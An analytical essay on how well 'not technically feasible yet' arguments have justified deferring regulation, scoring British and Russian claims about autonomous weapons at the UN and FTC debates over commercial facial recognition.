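# The track record of "not technically feasible yet" as an argument for deferring regulation

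## What the argument claims and how its record can be scored

In November 2017, Russia told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that the "lack of working samples" was the main problem in discussing autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. It opposed any preventive ban or restriction on them, as Defense One reported in *Russia to the United Nations* (2017).

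Versions of this argument appear in debates over many other technologies, including face identification (naming an unknown face by searching many stored ones), deepfakes (recordings or images, made by machine learning, of real people doing or saying things they did not) and general-purpose AI models such as the large language models behind chatbots. The argument starts from a feasibility claim, which is that a capability does not exist yet or will not exist for a long time. It treats that claim as a reason for deferral, which means making no binding rule for the time being. The feasibility claim can turn out right or wrong, and after some years anyone can look up when the capability arrived and whether a law was in place by then.

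There is a decent case for deferral. Legislators have limited time, and to write a rule about something nobody has built, they must guess what it will look like. Russia also warned in its statement that restrictions on weapons could hold back civilian work on the same technology. If a capability really is decades away, waiting does little harm and the eventual rule will probably be better informed.

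### From a distant capability to a rule that can wait

The argument is that the capability is distant, so harm from it is distant too, and a rule against that harm can therefore wait.

Even if the harm is distant, it doesn't necessarily follow that regulation should wait. That conclusion also depends on premises that people seldom state, namely that there will be warning before the capability arrives, that legislators can finish a law in the time that warning gives them, and that the later rule will be no harder to pass than an early one.

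A government that relies on warning needs somebody to watch for signs and some agreement on what counts as one. There was little such agreement at the Geneva meeting, which made almost no progress even on a definition. Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that Russian defence companies had themselves claimed to be developing autonomous weapons. Other attendees pointed to the arms maker Kalashnikov, which was already marketing weapons with autonomous targeting and firing. Marketing is weak evidence that a product works, but a government relying on warning would have to take it seriously as an early sign.

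In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) discuss a close relative of the feasibility argument, the demand that regulators wait for strong evidence of harm. They argue that setting the bar too high leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and they cite tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985 as debates in which calls for evidence delayed rules and protected industry. They still consider evidence necessary, and want the first AI rules to help governments identify and study the risks. Similarly, a government that defers a rule can still pay people to watch for the capability, but if it doesn't, it has no assurance that anyone else will.

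The premise about law-making time, meaning the years needed to draft, adopt and begin enforcing a binding rule, is easier to check but gets less attention. In some forums, nobody can estimate that time. The Geneva talks took place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose member states decide by consensus. A single government can therefore delay a treaty indefinitely, so even a very early warning may not leave enough time to adopt one.

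The evidence is mixed on whether a later rule is harder to pass. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the present and found that a weapon's newness can make a ban easier or harder. An early ban is easier for states to accept because their forces do not yet depend on the weapon and no office inside the military is defending it. But governments are reluctant to give up a weapon before they know how useful it will be, and at that stage they do not know how horrible it will be either. Governments did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until armies had used them.

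Early rules are also more likely to miss the harm they are meant to prevent. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 correctly foresaw that several new weapons, including gas, would cause trouble. But they banned projectiles filled with gas and left out gas released from canisters, and Germany used the gap in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth think preventive rules work better when they address what a weapon is meant to do and leave out technical details, because delegates cannot foresee those details.

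Outside arms control, there is a fair argument that waiting sometimes makes a rule easier to adopt. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how companies and users with an interest in a technology resist later limits on it. It also describes how advocates of pollution control often lost the first round or two and then won. As emissions grew, the harm became harder to deny, and as engineers improved the methods of control, the cost became harder to object to. Car makers put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators made them clean up. That sequence counts as a success only if the damage in the meantime is tolerable and reversible, which depends on the kind of harm and not on how far off the technology was.

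### Four claims that sound alike

"Not feasible yet" can stand for several different claims, and speakers often run them together:

- The capability does not exist.
- The capability exists but works badly.
- Nobody can yet define the capability well enough to write a rule about it.
- Existing law already covers it.

Only the claims of non-existence and of poor performance are feasibility claims. They concern the state of the technology, and a demonstration or a test can refute them. Difficulty with a definition is a drafting problem, and the sufficiency of existing law is a legal opinion; either could be a sound objection to regulating a technology that millions of people use every day. (A company that says a *safeguard* is not yet feasible is making a different claim again, about whether anyone could comply with a rule, and it falls outside the subject.)

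Russia's position at the UN contained at least three of the four. At talks there in April 2018, Russia complained in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) of "speculative discussions divorced from reality" and blamed them, in a single sentence, on the lack of operating weapons and of an agreed definition. Its delegates also maintained that international humanitarian law, the existing law of war, already applied to every kind of weapon.

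The complaint about definitions was connected to the claim that autonomous weapons did not exist. Many states wanted to define an autonomous weapon by its ability to identify a target and order the strike. The Russian Federation objected that this would include highly automated systems already in service, which it thought should not count. So autonomous weapons did not exist in 2018 under Russia's preferred definition, but some did under the one it rejected. Russia acknowledged in its paper that other states believed such weapons already existed. Anyone scoring a feasibility claim therefore first has to establish what the speaker said did not exist. Where that is disputed, it is sensible to score the claim under each definition and report both results.

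The claim that existing law is adequate causes a different difficulty. If the law of war already covers autonomous weapons adequately, it hardly matters how soon they appear. A government that also claims they are not yet feasible can therefore be proved wrong about feasibility without changing its vote. Likewise, the failure of a feasibility claim does not show that a new rule was needed.

Even the 2017 statement did not rest entirely on the weapons not existing yet. Thubron, in *Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots*, quotes Russia's concession in it that states had agreed preventive bans on prospective weapons before. Russia set those precedents aside because autonomous weapons were a "far more complex and wide class" that people understood only roughly. Whether or not that objection is sound, it is about complexity, so working samples would not answer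 it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem behind the dispute over when to regulate. He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know what those effects are and can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

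Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but impossible to foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the harms were obvious, the car was entrenched, and changing it meant also changing the many things that had come to depend on it.

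People who argue for deferral rely on the first half of this dilemma, that little is known about a technology early on, and tend to neglect the second, that the technology is hard to control later. Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. He did not recommend waiting or better forecasting, since he thought the effects of a new technology could not be predicted. He was writing about choices of technology, but his advice also applies fairly well to law. A statute that a legislature can easily amend meets the test, and so does deferral, as long as the technology does not become entrenched in the meantime.

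Croy objects that keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, and someone has to judge how much to spend. A person who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have judged how much to spend on monitoring it, so Collingridge's advice requires some of the foresight he said nobody has. Croy answers that predictability is a matter of degree. The electric car of 1990 was also a new technology, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

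In the case of AI, campaigners were describing the harms of autonomous weapons while governments were still denying that the weapons existed, which is nearly the reverse of what happened with the motor car. The campaigners could be wrong about the details, as the Hague delegates were. But the main uncertainty was when the weapons would arrive, and deferring regulation because a technology isn't feasible yet relies largely on predicting that date.

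Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but not absolute. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, remark that researchers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which included ways to keep control possible, such as keeping several technical options open and avoiding very large, inflexible systems. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest case of his dilemma, among the better-managed risks of the following decades. It attributes this to the danger being concentrated in a fairly small number of plants, where competent operators can build in several layers of protection. The article finds control most difficult where risks depend heavily on how people respond to a technology, or where the capability is diffuse and weakly defined. A general-purpose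 AI model, which developers can build into many kinds of products, seems much closer to that description than a reactor does.

### Four dates for each case

To compare cases as different as a weapon and a video-editing program, it helps to record the same few things about each:

- *c*, the date of the feasibility claim;
- *d*, the date of the first demonstration of the capability;
- *u*, the date of the first documented use outside a laboratory, or of the first documented harm;
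- *r*, the date of the first binding rule that covers it.

Lead time is the number of years from the claim to the first documented use, *u* − *c*. Time without rules is the number of years from that use to the first binding rule, *r* − *u*, which is negative if the rule came first.

Let *m* be law-making time, and suppose a legislature waits *w* years after the claim before it starts work. Its rule takes effect at *c* + *w* + *m*, which is before the first use only if *w* + *m* is less than the lead time, *u* − *c*. Deferral is therefore safe on timing only if the wait is shorter than the lead time minus the law-making time. If the lead time is no longer than the law-making time, the rule will not take effect before the first use even if the legislature starts work immediately.

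The demonstration is worth recording separately because legislators cannot know *u* in advance, and a demonstration is often the first sign that outsiders cannot easily dismiss. Suppose an official says in 2000 that a capability does not exist, a laboratory demonstrates it in 2006, someone uses it in 2008, and a law takes four years. Lead time is eight years, and the legislature could have waited almost until 2004. If it waits for the demonstration, its law arrives in 2010, two years late. The official's claim stayed true for six years, but it was still a poor reason to wait until somebody disproved it. Whether the claim was accurate and whether the deferral was wise are therefore separate questions, and a case can score well on only one of them.

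The dates are imperfect because documentation usually lags behind use, especially in war and policing. Measured lead times will therefore tend to be too long, which makes the claim look more accurate than it was. A rule can also be on time and still be bad, like the Hague declaration on gas.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is a precedent for scoring by dates. It identified when the first credible warning came for each of fourteen hazards, including 1896 for injuries from radiation, 1898 for asbestos, and 1974 for the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer. Readers could then judge whether governments might have acted sooner and at lower cost.

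That collection also illustrates the most serious problem with any such record, which is that mistaken deferrals are more likely to be recorded than correct ones. As Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, most of the cases in the *Late lessons* reports are ones where a warning existed and nobody took preventive action. Such failures leave victims and lawsuits. When an official correctly says that a technology is far off and no law follows, there is very little to write about afterwards.

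The bias can also run the other way, because critics of precaution keep their own lists. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, gathered 88 cases cited as regulation of trivial or non-existent risks and checked them against a stated definition. They found enough mislabelled cases to need categories for the mistakes.

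A fair record of feasibility claims therefore has to include technologies that did stay distant, such as the more ambitious kinds of nanotechnology, and cases where the law came first. Even then, it contains only a few hand-picked cases. These can show how the argument fails and when it holds up, but not what percentage of feasibility claims turn out to be wrong, because nobody has a list of all the claims that officials and companies have made.

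## Autonomous weapons at the United Nations, 2013 to 2026

Britain had answered a call for a ban by saying that the weapons did not exist before Russia made the same argument. In the spring of 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments to halt work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules. The House of Commons debated the idea on 17 June. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, replied that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and probably would not "for many years, if at all". He added that Britain had no plans to develop them but would not adopt a formal moratorium, because the Geneva Conventions were robust enough to regulate them.

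Burt gave two separate grounds, and the one about existing law would have been enough by itself. Over the next six years British and Russian officials used both, in different mixtures:

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Alistair Burt, British Foreign Office minister | The weapons do not exist and probably will not for many years; existing law is robust enough | Feasibility and existing law |
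| April 2015 | British Foreign Office | A prohibition is unnecessary because the law of war already provides sufficient regulation | Existing law |
| November 2017 | Russia, as Defense One reported | The "lack of working samples" is the main problem | Feasibility, along with the complexity of the weapons |
| April 2018 | Russian Federation | The talks are speculative because no such weapons operate and nobody agrees what they are | Feasibility and lack of a definition |
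| 2019 | British Ministry of Defence | A pre-emptive ban would be "premature" | Unclear |

The Foreign Office's 2015 statement to the *Guardian* contained no forecast. The 2019 statement is harder to classify. "Premature" is a feasibility claim if it means that the technology is too far off, but not if it means that governments that cannot agree on a definition are not ready to write a treaty.

The United States and Israel relied on the feasibility argument much less. American delegates described the subject as "future weapons" when CCW states first met to discuss it in May 2014, and asked that remotely piloted aircraft be excluded from the discussion. But the US Defense Department had issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, so American officials could hardly argue that there was nothing yet to write rules about. Israel's delegates mostly argued that the weapons might have advantages,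 including complying with the law of war better than human soldiers do, an argument that depends little on when the weapons arrive.

### How definitions kept the claim true

Whether Burt and the Russian delegation were right depends almost entirely on the definition of "autonomous weapon". The American directive defines one as any weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action. By that definition, autonomous weapons existed long before 2013. The Harpy, an Israeli flying bomb in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives onto enemy radars it detects, without anyone approving the individual target. Many warships carry guns that can pick out and shoot at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could give permission.

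British military doctrine set a much higher standard. From 2011 it called a system "autonomous" only if the system could understand "higher level intent and direction", meaning roughly that it could grasp what its commander was trying to achieve and work out how to do it. A machine that followed preset rules, so that anyone who knew the rules could predict its actions, counted only as "automated".

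Under the British definition, a drone that patrols an area, recognises tanks by their shape and attacks them without human approval was an automated weapon, because it could not understand why its commander wanted the tanks destroyed. The same was true of any weapon that engineers could have built in 2013 or were likely to build soon. Fully autonomous weapons therefore did not exist, and Britain could promise never to develop them without giving up anything it might want. The British claim was true under this definition, but it gave little indication of when armies would have weapons that chose their own targets, which was what worried the campaigners.

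Russia reached a similar result by refusing to count automated systems already in service. Its April 2018 paper also opposed any discussion of drones, arguing that they too were existing systems with a lot of autonomy. That left only a future weapon with an "advanced" level of artificial intelligence, and Russia thought delegates could form only a general idea of it at that stage.

If delegates apply that exclusion again each year, no system can ever count as an autonomous weapon. Discussion of a planned weapon is speculative, and once an army fields the weapon, it is excluded as an existing system with a high degree of autonomy. Russia did not say it would apply the rule this way, but nothing in the paper prevents it.

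Two other passages in the paper narrow the category further. Russia quoted its defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapon system, which excludes munitions. A small drone that destroys itself when it strikes is arguably a munition, and most of the weapons that later came closest to full autonomy are drones of that kind. Oddly, the same definition includes unmanned equipment under an operator's remote control, plenty of which already existed. Russia also argued that even an advanced autonomous system cannot function "without a human behind it", since somebody has to program it and order its use. That is a sensible point about who is responsible for a strike, but it is useless as a test of autonomy because every weapon would fail it.

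There was a respectable reason to want a narrow definition, since a treaty covering every weapon able to select and attack a target might ban the guns that protect ships, which few navies would accept. Russia maintained that its automated systems were selective enough to comply with the law of war and that more accurate guidance could reduce the risk to civilians. But a government can address these concerns by exempting particular weapons from the rules, without claiming that no autonomous weapons exist.

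In its April 2018 report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those that most other governments used. The committee thought this limited Britain's ability to take a meaningful part in the international debate. It asked the government to convene military and AI experts to agree on a new wording within eight months. The government replied in June that the Ministry of Defence had no plans to change the definition, and pointed out that there was no international agreement on one.

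The reply was correct that governments disagreed about the details, but it did not address the objection. Most governments were arguing about machines that select and attack targets, while Britain was talking about machines that understand intentions. In December 2023, another Lords committee found that the government by then had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon. The committee asked for one, and the government declined.

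### The battlefield record

The earliest well-known case in which autonomous weapons may have been used in combat is from Libya in 2020, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. In March 2021, the UN panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the panel, the weapons attacked without a data link to an operator, as their users had programmed them to do.

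This is weak evidence that a machine chose whom to attack. The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do and reported that it was on the battlefield, but did not identify a strike in which the drone had operated autonomously, or say that such a strike had killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but no public recording or wreckage disproves its claim.

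The evidence from Ukraine is much better, although most of it concerns a more limited kind of autonomy. Radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. Engineers on both sides responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks the target and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that Russian forces introduced terminal guidance in the second half of 2023 with the Lancet-3, an attack drone that could store the image of a target and follow it, and that Ukraine demonstrated similar drones in March 2024.

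Autonomous targeting often worked badly. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3 locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. In May 2025, after almost two years of testing, one Ukrainian manufacturer said the technology was still "raw". The cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres, and the drones had trouble following anything that moved. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both turned to a much simpler way to counter jamming, controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables.

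The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were "premature". It also relayed a report from a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist about a new Russian drone that flew in groups of two to six. The drone reportedly found, classified and selected targets itself and did not need an operator to authorise the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in tests. In the same weeks, Ukraine's digital minister announced a successful battlefield test of a large drone that he said could find targets on its own and release two smaller drones against them. The institute's analysts considered it unclear how autonomous such systems really were.

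Those findings are compatible, because the institute was asking whether AI drones had changed the war, while the feasibility claim concerns the first use of such a weapon, which comes earlier. A government could have cited the institute to justify waiting until autonomous weapons mattered militarily, but the institute's finding gave little support to any government that had said they did not exist.

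A year later, in June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about an earlier and more extreme case, a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about the middle of 2024. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched into what he called "Terminator mode", in which they looked for targets in a set area and attacked whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him explaining that the drones had no connection to anyone and sent back no video. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

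The evidence for this test is essentially one man's account. Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones, gave it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, he said that his present company had not taken part but that he knew about the project first hand. No recording of the attack exists, and the deaths are inferred from what the later drones showed. The area was under constant attack, so something else could have killed the soldiers.

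The Ukrainian government had good reason to keep quiet about the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack and had not confirmed the test by mid-August. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian commander said his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems and that people always made the key decisions. However, Mykhailo Fedorov, whom the government had recently removed as defence minister, said in an interview that July that Ukraine had tested full autonomy, but this does not establish that anyone died or that he meant the same test.

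The story is technically plausible, because it is far easier to build a drone that attacks anything resembling a person or a vehicle than one that can tell a Russian truck from a Ukrainian one. It is therefore compatible with a complaint by the head of another Ukrainian drone company, in the summer of 2024, that weak guidance algorithms were holding back his industry. If the test happened as Kokhanovskyy described it, the drones could not be trusted near Ukrainian troops or civilians, which would explain why there was only one test.

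The best evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, where a small Russian drone killed three people on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports what investigators found in the wreckage from this attack and others in the city. The drones had no antennas, so no pilot could have steered them by radio. They carried a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted the computer from this attack, so investigators could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and code showing what kinds of object it had been trained to attack, including propane tanks.

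Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who are not neutral, but journalists saw debris from two of the drones, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the computer was a Jetson Orin. The computer alone is weak evidence because it has been found in several types of Russian weapon. The missing antennas and the code are much stronger evidence. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

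Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as its target. Russian operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, and it chose what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks, only when it got close. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the software only picked the point of impact, much as terminal guidance does. But if the target was the tanks, the machine selected it.

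It seems more reasonable to say that the machine selected the target. A pilot using terminal guidance sees a truck and decides to destroy that truck, but the people who launched the Zaporizhzhia drone could not see what was at the petrol station when it arrived, or call off the attack if a bus had pulled in. The drone would therefore probably count as autonomous under the American definition. The old British definition would exclude it because it could not understand anyone's intentions; Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool". Russia's 2018 approach would exclude it from the discussion simply because it was a drone.

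The drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached the petrol station. The attack used machine target selection, but the machine did not select the three people who died.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Four months later the parties to the CCW met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set a 2026 deadline for starting treaty negotiations. In October a group of 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, had asked for a strict mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, describes their plan for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Before the conference opened, seven states also proposed launching negotiations. By its mid-point the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states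 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of his account of the closed meetings comes from delegates, so his explanations of motive deserve some caution.

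Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Over Friday night, supporters of a treaty made one concession after another. The proposed protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., the text still included negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both that phrase and the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m., delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

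The conference gave its group of governmental experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that states will decide only after drafting it whether it will be binding, and any state can then refuse. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

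Russia and the United States led the opposition to a treaty mandate, and Israel had also resisted a timetable for one before the conference. The United States preferred voluntary norms and largely wanted each state to set its own controls in line with the law of war. Russia raised procedural objections, maintained that existing law already governed autonomous weapons, and repeated its 2018 argument that the CCW must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

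Neither JURIST nor Løvold records any government arguing that the weapons did not exist. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), even activists, who had the most reason to stress how far the technology had come, said that armies had used drones able to strike independently in only a few cases and that there had been no widespread rollout. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

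### The four dates

The parties never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, so the claims need to be scored under more than one. Britain made the feasibility claim, *c*, in June 2013, and Russia made it in November 2017.

| What counts as an autonomous weapon | First demonstration (*d*) | First documented use (*u*) | Lead time from 2013 | Lead time from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any weapon that selects and attacks once activated | By the 1990s | In service by the 1990s | None | None |
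| The same, but using machine learning to recognise targets | No agreed date; Russian firms were marketing the idea by 2017 | March 2020 (weak evidence), mid-2024 (one witness) or July 2026 (wreckage) | 7, 11 or 13 years | 2, 6½ or nearly 9 years |
| A machine that understands higher-level intent | None | None | Still running | Still running |

The middle row is the fairest test because it describes what campaigners feared without including the naval guns that almost nobody wanted to ban. By that test, Burt's forecast of "many years" was reasonable, since the weapons took somewhere between seven and thirteen years to appear. He was wrong only in suggesting that they might never come. Russia made no forecast in 2017, so only its statement about the situation at the time can be checked. There may well have been no working samples of this kind then, but Russia gave no reason to expect that this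 would last, and its own arms industry was advertising the opposite.

The first binding rule, *r*, has no date yet. Drafting cannot end before 2028, and ratification would come after that. The period without a binding rule has already lasted more than six years if the Libyan report is right about the Kargu-2, or five months if only Zaporizhzhia counts. Russia would reject this count because it holds that the law of war has always covered these weapons. Most governments at the conference thought that nobody had written that law with automated targeting in mind.

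CCW states began discussing the weapons in May 2014, only eleven months after Burt spoke. They had still not agreed to negotiate when his lead time ended, even on the longest estimate of thirteen years. In this forum, then, even an accurate forecast that the weapons were more than a decade away would not have justified waiting. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecast, since law-making was slow partly because some governments kept objecting. The same convention can act early, since it banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them.

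### Whether feasibility was the real reason

Russia's opposition to a treaty outlasted its claim that the weapons did not exist. If the lack of working samples had been its main objection, its opposition should have weakened as samples appeared, and Russia's own forces were apparently supplying them. Instead, Russia continued to make arguments that it had already been making in 2018 and that do not depend on the state of the technology.

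The Russian Federation had also been fairly open in 2018 about wanting such weapons. It wrote that under certain conditions machines would identify targets and order strikes better than people, and it did not see taking those functions away from machines as promising. It wanted to keep its existing automated systems and let each state decide what forms human control should take. A government with those views has reason to oppose a ban whether or not the weapons work yet.

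Russia may still have meant what it said in 2017. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of the Russian military, told Defense One at the time that the Russians were unsure how AI-driven robots would function in battle. Their defence ministry had launched a plan in 2014 to develop military robots through 2025, which suggests that it expected the weapons but did not yet have them. The invasion of Ukraine then gave Russia a strong reason to keep a weapon it had previously only been curious about. If that is what happened, the deferral did more harm than if Russia had always been determined to refuse, because Russia might have accepted some limits during a period when nobody was negotiating any. The public record is not enough to establish which account is right, though the 2018 paper makes the more cynical one easier to believe.

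The British position is also puzzling, because a government that does not expect a weapon to exist for many years, and does not intend to build it, would lose very little by agreeing to a ban. British officials most likely feared that a treaty would use a broader definition than theirs and ban weapons that Britain did want. If so, their real objection was to the definition, and they could have made it without any forecast. Britain was not among the 50 states that asked for a negotiating mandate in October 2026.

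## Facial recognition in the United States, 2008 to 2026

In July 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, told a Senate subcommittee that companies did not yet seem able to identify strangers in streets and shops "on a wide scale". Recent research suggested that they might soon be able to. Its testimony, *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2012), covered only commercial uses and excluded use by the police or other government bodies and any use for security.

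FTC staff were already drafting recommendations for companies, and the agency was not arguing for deferral. But one commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, thought the same evidence was a reason to hold back. In October 2012 he argued that the technology was not advanced enough, and misuse was not likely enough, to justify even voluntary guidelines.

### The Carnegie Mellon experiments

The FTC based its "soon" on research from Carnegie Mellon University. *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014) describes three experiments, whose results were first presented in August 2011. The experiments used commercial software and photos anyone could find online.

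In the first, they collected about 111,000 faces from the public Facebook photos of people who seemed to live in one city. They compared these with about 5,800 profiles from a dating site where members use pseudonyms. The software made more than 500 million comparisons in 15 hours, and human graders then judged the best match for each profile. A majority of graders accepted the match for about 10% of profiles, and at least two-thirds accepted it for 6%. Nobody could check these matches against the members' real names, so some may have been lookalikes.

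The second experiment was more convincing because the subjects could confirm the result. The researchers photographed 93 people, nearly all of them students, in the entrance of a campus building. While each person filled in a survey, the software searched for their face in photos from the college's Facebook network. It found about a third of the subjects, and each search took roughly three seconds.

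In the third experiment, the researchers used people's faces to infer other facts about them. Eighteen of the people identified on campus agreed to check the inferences. For three of them, the researchers correctly guessed the first five digits of their Social Security numbers within two attempts. The researchers also built a phone app that did all of this in real time, but chose not to release it.

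A city and a college are much easier to search than a country. In his evidence to the subcommittee, published as *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* (Acquisti, 2012), the lead researcher estimated that comparing one face with 280 million Americans would take his equipment over four hours. A search that large would also turn up many lookalikes. The software worked less well in poor light or when heads were turned, and many people had no suitable photo online. The FTC acknowledged in a footnote that the results might not hold on a larger scale.

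Acquisti thought these limits were temporary. Error rates were halving about every two years, computing was getting cheaper, and social networks were accumulating named photos. He expected real-time identification on a mass scale to be feasible "within a few years".

He also thought that companies were holding back more because they feared their customers' reaction than because of technical limits. There was some support for this. Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had said that the company built such a system and withheld it because it was too dangerous, according to eWeek. The lack of a product on the market was therefore poor evidence that nobody could build one.

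### Rosch's dissent

On 22 October 2012, the FTC published its staff's recommendations on facial recognition. The most important was that companies should get a person's consent before revealing that person's name to someone who could not otherwise identify them. The recommendations were voluntary, and the FTC said they were not a template for enforcement where they went beyond existing law. The staff thought it helpful that commercial use was "still young", because companies could build in privacy from the start.

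Rosch cast the only vote against publication. He had already complained, in *Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch, Dissenting in Part* (2012), that the July testimony was full of words like "possibly" and "may", and described privacy losses that were not happening. In October, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch* (2012), he made three claims about the facts:

- Nothing in the staff report indicated that the technology was advanced enough to create safety risks amounting to tangible injury.
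- Nothing showed that misuse had occurred or was likely in the near future, so it was "premature" to recommend safeguards that might be costly.
- If misuse did occur, the Commission "can and will act promptly".

His other objections did not depend on the state of the technology. He thought the FTC should use its power against unfair practices only where there was tangible injury, and otherwise rely on its power against deception. He also pointed out that the staff had done no rigorous cost-benefit analysis, a fair criticism of advice aimed at a whole industry.

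*The Myth of Anonymity*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, attacked the report on different grounds. It argued that people in public have no anonymity to lose, since an acquaintance may recognise them at any moment. It conceded that face identification would make life easier for stalkers, but argued that binoculars and cars do too, and that stalking is already illegal. This argument is no weaker if the technology works perfectly, but being recognised occasionally by an acquaintance is quite different from being identifiable by everyone, all the time.

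### Testing the dissent against Rite Aid and Everalbum

In October 2012, the same month Rosch made his argument, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid began using face identification to look for suspected shoplifters. A Reuters investigation led it to stop in July 2020 (Fortune, 2023).

The FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) describes the agency's allegations in court. Rite Aid had assembled a database of tens of thousands of pictures, many blurry, of people it suspected of wrongdoing. The system produced thousands of false matches, sometimes linking customers to people suspected of offences thousands of miles away. Acting on these matches, staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

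Rite Aid settled but rejected the allegations. It called the system a pilot in a limited number of stores, according to Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid’s ‘Reckless’ Use*, but the FTC counted hundreds.

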